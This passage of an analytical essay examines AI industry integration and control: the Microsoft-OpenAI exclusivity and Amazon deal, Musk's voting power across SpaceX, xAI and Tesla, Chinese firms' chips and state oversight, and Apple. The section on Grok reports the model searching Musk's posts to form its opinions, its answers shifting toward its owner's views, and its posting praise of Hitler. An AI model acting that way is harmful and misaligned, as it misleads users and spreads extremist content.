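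The law has changed less. Britain's competition authority closed its inquiries into both of Anthropic's partnerships. In the United States, the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) calls the significance of the FTC's study uncertain, because the agency did the work under President Biden and his successor's administration decides what to do with it.

### OpenAI's deal with Amazon as a test

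Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and its supply contract gave it less control than ownership would have. It could not keep OpenAI's models off Amazon's cloud for as long as it liked, even though it had a clause for this purpose. The October 2025 agreement let OpenAI develop products with other companies but required any product delivered through an API to run only on Azure until AGI.

OpenAI then signed a deal with Amazon worth up to $50 billion. An article on index.vn describes the resulting conflict with Microsoft's exclusive rights as a legal danger for OpenAI, which the April 2026 amendment removed by ending the exclusivity. In return, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue from OpenAI's models, and its income from OpenAI until 2030 no longer depends on whether anyone declares AGI.

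A simplified example suggests why Microsoft would keep such a clause and then trade it away. Suppose 100 customers want to use OpenAI's models through Amazon. OpenAI earns 40 per customer on any cloud, and Azure earns another 30 per customer it hosts. If Microsoft forbids the sale, 40 of the customers move to Azure and 60 choose another developer's model.

| | Microsoft, with 27% of OpenAI | A company that owns all of OpenAI |
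|---|---|---|
| Allows sales through Amazon | 1,080 | 4,000 |
| Forbids them | 1,632 | 2,800 |

Microsoft gains by forbidding the sale, while a full owner would gain by allowing it. Microsoft keeps all of Azure's extra profit but bears only 27% of OpenAI's lost sales. With these margins, it prefers to forbid the sale if more than about 26% of the customers would move to Azure, compared with 57% for a full owner. So a minority investor with an exclusivity clause can have a stronger reason to shut out rivals than a full owner would.

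But forbidding the sale costs the two companies a combined 1,200, so OpenAI can afford to pay Microsoft to drop the clause, and both can gain. The April amendment looks like such a bargain. I invented the margins for illustration, and the example leaves out OpenAI's revenue payments, which give Microsoft another reason to allow sales elsewhere.

The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports that Microsoft's shares fell by about 3% on the news, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly. This suggests that investors thought Microsoft had given up something valuable, though one day's share prices are weak evidence.

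While the exclusivity lasted, it affected rival clouds much as a merger would have. Businesses could not get OpenAI's API on AWS, just as if Microsoft had owned OpenAI and kept the API off rival clouds. Microsoft could also use the technology, as an owner would. The partnership stopped resembling integration once the two companies wanted different things. An owner could have told OpenAI's managers to drop the Amazon deal, but Microsoft could only sue or bargain, and suing would have meant fighting the source of about a tenth of its revenue.

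Amazon has even less control over Anthropic. It could not stop Anthropic from also running Claude on Google's TPUs, which compete with Amazon's Trainium chips. If Amazon owned Anthropic, it would probably have kept far more of Claude's computing on its own hardware.

Microsoft's remaining rights are also temporary, unlike an owner's. Its licence to OpenAI's models expires in 2032. By then, Microsoft will need MAI models good enough to replace OpenAI's in Copilot, or it will have to negotiate a new licence with OpenAI, which can already sell through every other large cloud.

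## SpaceX, xAI, X and Tesla: layers joined by one controlling shareholder

Elon Musk is chief executive of both SpaceX and Tesla, so he can direct both companies, although neither controls the other. Microsoft, by contrast, had to bargain with OpenAI because its investment did not give it control. SpaceX launches rockets, runs the Starlink satellite internet service, and owns the AI developer xAI and the social network X. Tesla makes electric cars and is developing humanoid robots.

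### Four companies become two

Musk bought Twitter in 2022, later renamed it X, and founded xAI in 2023. In March 2025 xAI bought X with its own shares. Musk said the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, also with shares, in a deal that reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. SpaceX later renamed the xAI business SpaceXAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before it went public, describes both purchases as transactions between companies under common control. Musk was on both sides of each deal, so the prices were not negotiated between independent owners.

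SpaceX's shares began trading on June 12, 2026. *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) reports proceeds of about $85.7 billion.

In October Musk told investors that SpaceX and Tesla had each formed a committee to consider a merger, which he called "a good idea" (Mathis, 2026, *Elon Musk could consolidate his power in SpaceX-Tesla megamerger*). Tesla was more guarded, referring in its filing only to "deepening" the relationship (Law360, *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*). By late November the two sides were discussing an all-stock deal that they might sign before the end of the year.

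On December 7, SpaceX and Tesla announced that they had ended merger talks because they could not agree on price and other terms, according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). Both have dissolved their committees, and they remain separate companies.

Tesla's shares fell by about 8% in early trading that day and SpaceX's rose by about 2%. *Tesla and SpaceX Call Off Merger Talks After Valuation Deadlock* (Faisal, 2026) puts Tesla's market value just beforehand at $1.62 trillion and SpaceX's at $1.8 trillion. Tesla's investors lost around $130 billion on paper, while SpaceX's gained around $36 billion. Investors had probably expected SpaceX to pay a generous price for Tesla, though a few hours of trading are weak evidence of this.

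### What the companies run and what they plan

| Layer | Operating | Planned or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tesla's own designs for its cars; Nvidia chips in the data centres | Terafab, a joint chip factory in Texas |
| Data centres | Colossus and part of Colossus II, with 1.4 gigawatts in mid-2026 | Up to 20 gigawatts by the end of 2027 |
| Models | Grok 4.5 | Grok 5, in training in May 2026 |
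| Routes to users | X, the Grok app, the Cursor programming tool, Tesla's cars, Starlink | Tesla's humanoid robots |

The group is weakest in chips. Musk has described Terafab, a planned chip factory, as central to getting enough semiconductors for Tesla and SpaceX, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla, SpaceX call off merger talks after valuation deadlock* (2026). No company discussed so far fabricates its own AI chips, so a working Terafab would take Musk's companies one step further up the supply chain than Google. But it would still need lithography machines from ASML, and a new chip factory usually takes years to reach high output.

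Data centres are growing much faster. SiliconANGLE reports that SpaceX's computing capacity rose from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to mid-2026. SpaceX wants up to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling for AI by the end of 2027. S&P Global (2026) considers about 15 more realistic, which would still be roughly ten times the mid-2026 figure.

SpaceX invested $15.8 billion in AI in the second quarter of 2026, six times its AI business's revenue. That business lost $1.26 billion before interest and tax. Starlink, the only profitable part of SpaceX, made $1.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Starlink helps fund SpaceX's AI investment as search advertising does Google's, but on a far smaller scale, and SpaceX has had to raise most of the money from outside.

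Starlink's 12 million subscribers do not give Grok much of an advantage. They can use any chatbot over their connection, and Starlink does not come with a default assistant the way an Android phone does. X gives Grok better access to users, because Grok is built into it and answers people's questions in public replies.

SpaceX also rents computing to its competitors. Its customers include Anthropic, Google and the AI developer Reflection AI, according to ICTbusiness. Cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter. About $1.5 billion of that, or 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue, came from one customer, almost certainly Anthropic. Anthropic was still paying a reduced fee in May and June, according to the listing document quoted by Willison (2026). At the full fee of $1.25 billion a month, it pays $3.75 billion a quarter, more than the entire AI business earned in the second quarter.

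Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* argues that a company whose main advantage was Grok would not rent the servers that train it to a direct competitor. That seems right. The contract suggests that SpaceX's data centres are currently worth more to its business than its models. Refusing to supply Anthropic would also be very expensive for SpaceX, at least until Grok earns enough to replace the rent.

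### How supervoting shares work

Supervoting shares carry extra votes. Suppose a company has 90 shares with one vote each and 10 supervoting shares with ten votes each. Someone who owns only the 10 supervoting shares has a tenth of the company's shares but 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, which is enough to win any vote that needs a simple majority.

SpaceX sold the public Class A shares, with one vote each. Musk mainly owns Class B shares, with ten. The June filing lists his holding as 849 million Class A shares and 5,569 million Class B shares, of which 350 million are options that he has yet to exercise. The sum is as follows:

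- Musk's votes are 849 million + 10 × 5,569 million, or about 56.5 billion.
- All votes, including those from his options, come to about 67.0 billion.
- His share is 56.5 ÷ 67.0, or 84.4%.

The widely reported figure of 84% is therefore correct, but it includes shares that Musk had options to buy and did not yet own. Without those options, the same count gives 83.5%. The prospectus cover gives 82.4% because it leaves out the options and uses slightly different totals for the two share classes.

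His ownership stake is smaller, at about 46% of all shares. About 1.3 billion of his Class B shares are restricted, so he keeps them only if SpaceX meets performance and other conditions. He can already vote them, and they carry about a fifth of all votes. Without them, his voting power would be about 79%, the figure in a protest letter from pension fund officials that Fortune reported before the listing.

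Class B shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them, so selling would slowly weaken Musk's control. But if other Class B holders kept theirs, he would still have most of the votes with about 12% of SpaceX's shares. Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors by themselves. Musk could keep control of those seats with just a majority of Class B shares, which could be as little as 3 to 4% of the company.

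**Tesla.** Every Tesla share has one vote. The People's Pharmacy's *How Much Tesla Does Elon Own*, an unusual source for shareholding data, summarises an April 2026 filing that puts Musk's holding at 717 million shares, or 20.3%. The 717 million includes 304 million options he regained when Delaware's Supreme Court restored his 2018 pay package.

Musk's percentage of Tesla depends on which total share count one uses. Glass Lewis (2025), which advises investors on how to vote, counted 3,325 million Tesla shares in October 2025. Musk's holding, including options, is just under 20% of that total. Tesla (2026) reported 3,752 million shares in January, which would put his holding at less than 18%. The later total probably includes performance shares from Musk's new pay plan that he has not earned. Without the options, his shares amount to 11 or 12%, depending on the total.

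**A combined company.** Reports during the talks suggested that Musk would have about 74% of the votes after a merger of SpaceX and Tesla. The terms were never settled, but a rough calculation from market values gives a similar figure. Tesla was worth 90% as much as SpaceX, so if SpaceX had issued one-vote shares to Tesla's owners at market prices, it would have issued around 11.9 billion. Musk would then have had 73 to 75% of the votes, depending on whether he exercised his Tesla options.

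*SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026) gives a much lower estimate. SpaceX would have had to pay more than four times Tesla's market value to bring Musk's share of the votes down to 56%, so the price of Tesla can't explain the difference. The estimate makes sense only if Musk gave up some of his extra votes.

A merger between Tesla and SpaceX would have reduced Musk's share of SpaceX's votes from 84% to about 74%, which would have made little difference because he needs only half. Tesla's other shareholders would have gone from about 80% of the votes in Tesla to about 12% in the new company. Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, writes that a merger would dilute every shareholder except Musk, but these figures show that his voting share would have fallen too.

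### What other people can still stop

SpaceX's board can't remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Only a majority of Class B votes can, and he holds more than nine-tenths of that class. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* quotes Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School, who calls this provision "not common". Boards usually decide whether to remove a chief executive, and a controlling shareholder who disagrees has to replace the board. Class B holders also vote separately on certain mergers, so Musk can block those too.

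SpaceX's rules also limit shareholder lawsuits. In its letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, asked SpaceX to drop several of these rules. Shareholders may not bring class actions, and must take most disputes to a Texas business court or, failing that, to arbitration. To sue on the company's behalf, a shareholder needs 3% of the shares, which cost about $54 billion at early December prices. The extra votes have no expiry date, but the council wanted them to end within seven years unless each share class voted to keep them.

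Under the charter, SpaceX also gives up its claim to certain business opportunities that come to Musk and allows him to compete with it. If he thinks of a new robot or chip, he has considerable freedom to decide which of his companies gets it, and outside investors in the others may have little recourse.

Tesla's shareholders can block a merger. *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026) points out that Tesla's rules required the support of half of all its shares, counting those whose owners don't vote. If Musk votes 12% of the shares and the owners of a quarter of the rest don't vote, he needs 58% of the other votes. If he has exercised his options and votes 20%, he needs 50% at the same turnout.

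Legal experts nevertheless told The Business Times in June that shareholders who objected could do little (*Elon Musk's next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla*, 2026). The collapse of the talks is some evidence against that view. Musk wanted the merger but stayed out of the negotiations because of his conflict of interest, and committees of directors then failed to agree on a price. Outsiders cannot know how hard each committee pushed, or whether Musk will try again at different prices.

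Shareholder lawsuits against Musk have had mixed results. A Delaware judge cancelled his Tesla pay package in 2024, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2025. Tesla had by then moved its legal home to Texas. Shareholders also sued over Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar energy company in which Musk was the largest shareholder. The judge criticised his involvement but found the price fair. Shareholders who sue can win money years later, but they rarely stop a merger.

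Regulators could have caused more trouble for a merger. Washington and Beijing would both have had reasons to examine it, because Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai and SpaceX is a major Pentagon contractor.

### Founder control at other companies

Other founders besides Musk hold supervoting shares. The SpaceX figures below are from its June 2026 filing. Those for Alphabet, Meta and Amazon are rounded figures for 2025.

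| Company | Main individual holder | Share of the company | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 46% | 82–84% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | about 13% | about 61% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together | about 12% | about 52% |
| Tesla | Elon Musk | 11–12%, or up to 20% with options | the same |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos | under 10% | the same |
| Microsoft | nobody with a large stake | n/a | n/a |

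Shares with extra votes matter more to Zuckerberg's control of Meta than to Musk's control of SpaceX. With one vote per share, Musk would still have nearly half of SpaceX's votes, while Zuckerberg would have about an eighth of Meta's and could lose control of it. Musk, who owns 46% of SpaceX, also bears much of the cost of a bad decision there, while Zuckerberg bears a far smaller part of Meta's losses.

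At Alphabet, Page and Brin can outvote all other shareholders if they vote together, but neither has a majority alone. Sundar Pichai runs the company day to day, and the founders can replace the board that appoints him.

At Microsoft and Amazon, no shareholder can decide a vote alone. Microsoft's largest owners are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which hold shares for millions of savers and seldom try to run companies. Executives there have plenty of freedom while profits are good, but directors can dismiss the chief executive, who can't respond by replacing them.

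### Musk's opinions, X and Grok

Several episodes suggest that Musk's wishes have affected what X and Grok show people.

In February 2023, a post by Joe Biden about the Super Bowl drew more views than one by Musk. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that about 80 people at Twitter then worked on the problem, and that engineers raised the ranking of Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. Musk denied that his posts had received an abnormal boost and said six months of data on likes and views supported him.

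The clearest case involving Grok came in July 2025, after it told a user that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The New York Times reported that by the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, a subject Musk often raises. The newspaper also tested successive versions of Grok's instructions on political questions and found that the answers to more than half had moved to the right. Musk says he wants Grok to seek the truth and avoid the political bias he sees in other chatbots.

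xAI has twice blamed an employee for unapproved changes to Grok's instructions. In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said a recent recruit from OpenAI had added it without approval, and that Musk was not involved. Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Musk had often made similar claims. The company said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish the instructions and stop employees from changing them without review.

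Both explanations may be true. If so, Musk did not have to ask for a change that suited him, because an employee could guess what he would like and xAI had no reliable check to stop the change.

Grok 4, released in July 2025, did something similar without an employee's intervention. When users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for the company's or Musk's. xAI changed the model's instructions to discourage this.

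The same month, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, a few days after Musk announced that it was much improved. The company apologised and blamed old instructions that told Grok not to worry about offending people and made it copy extremist posts by users. This is weak evidence that Musk influenced particular answers, since nothing suggests that he wanted the result. But it shows that a change in Grok's instructions could reach millions of readers with few checks when the same company owned the model and the network.

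### Speed and shared engineering against lost vetoes

Musk argued that SpaceX and Tesla could work together more closely on chip design, robotics and software if they merged (Rao and Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*). Tesla's robots need AI models and chips, and xAI develops models and needs chips too. Two separate companies have to agree on a price for everything they share, and each has to show its own investors that the price is fair. A merged company could assign engineers to shared work without negotiating a price.

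Some evidence suggests that unified control helps a company build quickly. xAI says it built the first part of Colossus in about four months in 2024, when such projects commonly took years. SpaceX then added a gigawatt of capacity in a year while Starlink's profits supported the AI business. But xAI built the first part before SpaceX owned xAI, so that speed came from Musk's control of xAI and his willingness to spend, and did not require a merger.

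SpaceX and Tesla are already planning Terafab together and have a joint software project called Macrohard. In 2024 CNBC reported that Musk had told Nvidia to send X and xAI thousands of chips reserved for Tesla. Musk said Tesla had nowhere to install them and they would have sat in a warehouse. He may well have been right, but Tesla's shareholders had no say in whether the company should give up its place in the queue.

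A merger would have made such transfers easier and removed most of the remaining ways to object to them. Today each company has its own board, and the price of anything Tesla buys from SpaceX has to appear in the accounts. In a single company, Musk could move chips, engineers or data between cars, robots and Grok as an ordinary management decision. He could also cut off an outside customer that depends on any of these layers without persuading a second board, which would make each potential chokepoint more dangerous.

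Musk can already coordinate the two companies in most of the ways he described, so the gain in speed would have been modest. But the loss of vetoes would have been large, because Tesla is the only one of his main companies where other shareholders can outvote him.

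## Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance: integration under export controls and party-state oversight

At China's large technology companies, the Communist Party and the state can overrule even a founder who controls the shareholder vote, as Musk does at SpaceX. These companies have built their stacks under that oversight and under US export controls, which restrict which American chips they may buy.

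| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Routes to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Zhenwu, from its subsidiary T-Head | Alibaba Cloud | Qwen | Taobao and other shops, Qwen app |
| Huawei | Ascend | Huawei Cloud | Pangu | Phones and other devices running HarmonyOS |
| Baidu | Kunlun | Baidu AI Cloud | Ernie | Search engine |
| Tencent | Its own designs and a stake in the chip designer Enflame | Tencent Cloud | Hunyuan | WeChat |
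| ByteDance | Its own designs | Volcano Engine | Doubao | Douyin, TikTok, Doubao app |

Baidu was early in chips, cloud computing, models and consumer products, but its search engine gives it weaker access to users than Tencent has through WeChat, the messaging and payment app that more than a billion people use. Tencent has been willing to offer other developers' models in WeChat, and in 2025 it added one from the Chinese lab DeepSeek to the app's search. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, is very popular and needs enormous amounts of computing to run.

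### Alibaba

T-Head's current chip, the Zhenwu M890, became available to cloud customers in August 2026, in linked systems that can run models with more than two trillion parameters. Its successor, the V900, is due in the first quarter of 2027. The newest Qwen model, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters.

Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 53% in a year to 61.0 billion yuan (about $9 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about 30% of Google Cloud's. According to 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, the cloud business earned an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan, while the division that develops Qwen and its apps lost 10.5 billion. The e-commerce group's adjusted profit of 38.9 billion yuan, reported in Yicai's *阿里最新财报* (2026), more than covered the difference. Alibaba can therefore use e-commerce profits to support its AI business, as Google does with profits from search advertising.

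The Qwen app can handle tasks in more than 20 kinds of service, including shopping, travel and local services, according to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026). Many of those tasks end in a shop that Alibaba owns, and its premium shopping programme has about 66 million members. But the payment service Alipay belongs to Ant Group, of which Alibaba owns only about a third.

Owning the shops also lets Alibaba keep other companies' assistants out. An assistant that can't open Alibaba's Taobao or Tencent's WeChat is of limited use on a Chinese phone. In December 2025 ByteDance released a phone assistant that operated apps by reading the screen and tapping it as a user would. Users soon found that WeChat and Taobao were restricting their logins, and ByteDance cut the feature back. Tencent said its ordinary security checks might have caused the WeChat restrictions.

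### Huawei

Huawei is stronger than Alibaba in hardware but weaker in models. Its phones run HarmonyOS, which it developed after American restrictions in 2019 cut its new phones off from Google's apps. Its cloud runs on its own Ascend chips, and it makes much of the networking equipment that connects them.

Huawei has its Pangu models but no frontier lab (Shan and Patel, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026), so it needs outside developers to prove that its Ascend chips can train and run leading models.

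Huawei also can't make enough chips. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell them worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded supply, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. By December its cloud business was offering to rent its newest chip, the Ascend 950, to customers abroad. Huawei can later move rented chips to other work, as Google can with its TPUs.

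### Why they design chips, and where that stops

Google saves money by designing its own chips, called TPUs, but for Alibaba access matters more than cost. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022 and has changed the rules several times, so Alibaba has good reason to design its own chips even if they are worse than Nvidia's.

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors in November that new export rules on computing would affect its products in 2027. He expects cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45% that year, and said Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and investment. He also expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028 as supplies of T-Head's chips increase, a forecast that depends on suppliers Alibaba doesn't own.

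Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Epoch AI's report on Huawei's chip plans estimates that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Huawei could make up for this by using larger pieces of silicon, but defects are scattered across a wafer, so a larger piece is more likely to contain one. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 26% of 665-square-millimetre pieces would have no defect, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre pieces. Huawei used pieces of roughly these sizes in its 2025 chip and the Ascend 950, respectively.

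**Memory** is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, of which only about 240,000 will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower kind, so they are better suited to reading a user's prompt than to writing the reply, which depends more on fast memory.

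Huawei's total 2026 output is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the gap at roughly 25 times. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would still be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028.

Alibaba and Baidu need the same scarce memory for their chips as Huawei does. A company that designs its own chips stops depending on Nvidia but has to compete for supply from Chinese memory makers. Until those makers expand production, each extra Zhenwu chip Alibaba makes may mean that Huawei can make one fewer Ascend.

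Foreign computing power therefore still matters a great deal to China. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that remote access to foreign clouds gives China the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, slightly more than Huawei will produce all year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A single US licensing decision could thus affect what Alibaba and ByteDance can do more than several years of their own chip design would.

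**Energy.** Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72. Huawei's system has more total computing power but draws 559 kilowatts against 145, so it uses about 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* notes that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire American grid has. Cheap electricity makes the inefficiency tolerable but doesn't increase the supply of chips.

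### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that its computing capacity is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye began with satellite images. The size and number of cooling units on a roof indicate how much heat a building can shed, and so how much power its computers can draw. Moving fans leave coloured smears in the images, which helped them tell which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation, to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model.

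Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips at its Horinger site, and the 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the gap in computing power between the United States and China. Colossus 2 has 14 times Horinger's capacity, but the United States has received only about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) reports that another data centre in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100-equivalents, also on Ascend chips, and that ByteDance possibly owns and uses them. If so, one of Huawei's most important chip customers competes with it in cloud computing and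 models, much as Anthropic does with Google.

### DeepSeek on Ascend chips

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei has made real progress in running finished models, which is easier than training them.

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chip. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles a large volume of live traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. The median wait for the first token of a reply was 277 milliseconds, and each reply then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, which is fast enough for a commercial product.

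DeepSeek also reported that each Ascend chip took in 929,600 input tokens a second, but 97.2% of them came from a cache of text that the system had already processed, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). Excluding cached tokens, the figure is about 26,000. DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic runs on Ascend, and the same code supports Nvidia's chips.

Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. In their account, Huawei supplies computing that DeepSeek can't buy elsewhere, and DeepSeek contributes the workloads and engineering that make the chips useful for its models. The arrangement resembles Amazon's with Anthropic, which helped prove Amazon's Trainium chips.

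Evidence on training is thinner. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips can already train very large models, though training on them probably costs more than training on Nvidia's.

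### Giving the model away to sell the cloud

Alibaba has released many Qwen models with open weights, as Amazon did with Ergo, so anyone can download and run them. Alibaba can't cut off a user who has a copy, and it can't charge much for access when any other cloud can offer the same model. A full-stack company that does this gives up most of its power in the model layer, but it may still gain if the free model brings customers to its cloud.

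Releasing a model's weights suits a company with a large cloud and little income from models, which describes Alibaba better than OpenAI. Suppose customers use 100 units of a closed model a day, all on its developer's cloud. The developer earns a profit of 20 per unit on the model and 10 on the computing, or 3,000 a day in total. It then releases the weights, and competition eliminates its profit on the model. If its cloud hosts 30% of all use, total use must grow tenfold before it earns 3,000 again. But if customers had been willing to pay only 2 per unit for the model, the developer would have been earning 1,200 before the release, and fourfold growth would be enough.

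Alibaba's results are consistent with this strategy but don't prove it. Its revenue from AI-related cloud products has more than doubled year on year for 13 consecutive quarters, but outsiders can't tell how many customers came because of the free Qwen models. Alibaba has also hedged by reserving earlier models in its top Max series for its own services.

Export controls give Chinese developers another reason to release weights. A company without enough chips to serve foreign customers can let them run its models on chips they buy or rent themselves. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the controls to the growing use of open models that need less computing. But someone who runs Qwen on Amazon's cloud pays Amazon, so much of the foreign demand brings Alibaba reputation but little revenue.

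### What the party-state can compel

Chinese officials have several ways to direct these companies. Some have legal force and others work mainly through the threat of something worse.

| Instrument | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | A halt to a payment service, game, app or share listing | Blocks a business more easily than it builds one |
| Model registration | Safety testing and censorship before a public launch | Does not cover internal use or services offered only abroad |
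| Party committees | A hearing for party policy inside the company, and attention to staff and appointments | No general legal power to overrule a private company's board |
| Small state shareholdings | A board seat, sometimes with a veto over content | Usually cover one subsidiary |
| Regulatory campaigns | Fines, restructuring and the end of whole business practices | Costly to growth and investment |

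Registration is the form of oversight most specific to AI. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. Registration therefore lets officials shape what a chatbot will discuss, but it doesn't let them choose the model's architecture or decide who gets the chips.

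In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for the company's Chinese apps, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The state took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. These small stakes, often called golden shares, give the state a say in content decisions without the cost of buying the company.

The regulatory campaign of 2020 and 2021 went much further. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later the regulators stopped Ant's listing, which would have been the largest in history. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites. Tencent had to give up exclusive music rights. Alibaba and Tencent each pledged 100 billion yuan to social causes, although no law required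 it. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

### Whether the companies can bargain

This history supports the claim that no Chinese technology company can be an independent centre of power. Ma's fortune, global reputation and control of a payment system with hundreds of millions of users did not protect him. Even so, the companies do not simply do what officials want.

In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. They kept refusing until the campaign, when regulators required Ant to move such data into a new company with state shareholders. The companies could resist one agency for years, but they could not resist the central leadership once it made the matter a priority.

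Officials have also retreated from proposed rules. The draft AI rules of April 2023 would have required developers to retrain a model within three months to stop it repeating a prohibited answer. After companies and scholars commented, officials dropped the deadline and exempted research and internal use from the final rules. In December 2023 the games regulator proposed limits on spending in online games, and Tencent's shares fell by 12% in a day. The draft disappeared from the regulator's website a month later. This is better evidence of investors' power than of Tencent's lobbying, though Tencent benefited.

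Chips also give the companies influence, because Beijing wants them to buy Chinese chips but also wants leading models. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, but DeepSeek returned to Nvidia when the training failed. Huawei probably has the strongest position of the five, because the state has no good substitute for its chip designers. It also has the least reason to use that position against Beijing, because the policy of buying Chinese chips brings it customers.

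The companies can bargain over methods, timing and cost, especially when agencies disagree or growth is weak, but they can't openly defy the leadership on something it considers vital. That makes their founders less dangerous as independent rulers than Musk or Zuckerberg might be. Integration can still do harm, because a state order to Huawei can reach chips, data centres and phones through one management, whereas separate owners would each have to comply and might object or delay. Open weights are harder for the state to control, since neither Alibaba nor Beijing can take back a Qwen model once someone abroad has downloaded it.

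## Apple: chips and devices without a leading model

Huawei makes phones and chips but relies on outside developers such as DeepSeek for leading models. Apple is in a similar position but has far more money. It designs the processors in its products, writes their operating systems and decides which apps iPhone owners can easily install, but its own AI models fell behind. Its results are a good test of whether a company with strong chips and access to users also needs to own a leading model.

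Apple's sales have not suffered so far. Apple (2026) reported record revenue of $479 billion for the fiscal year ending in September 2026. In the last quarter, iPhone revenue rose 17.5%, according to figures Tsai (2026) collected in *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results*.

### Chips, devices and permissions

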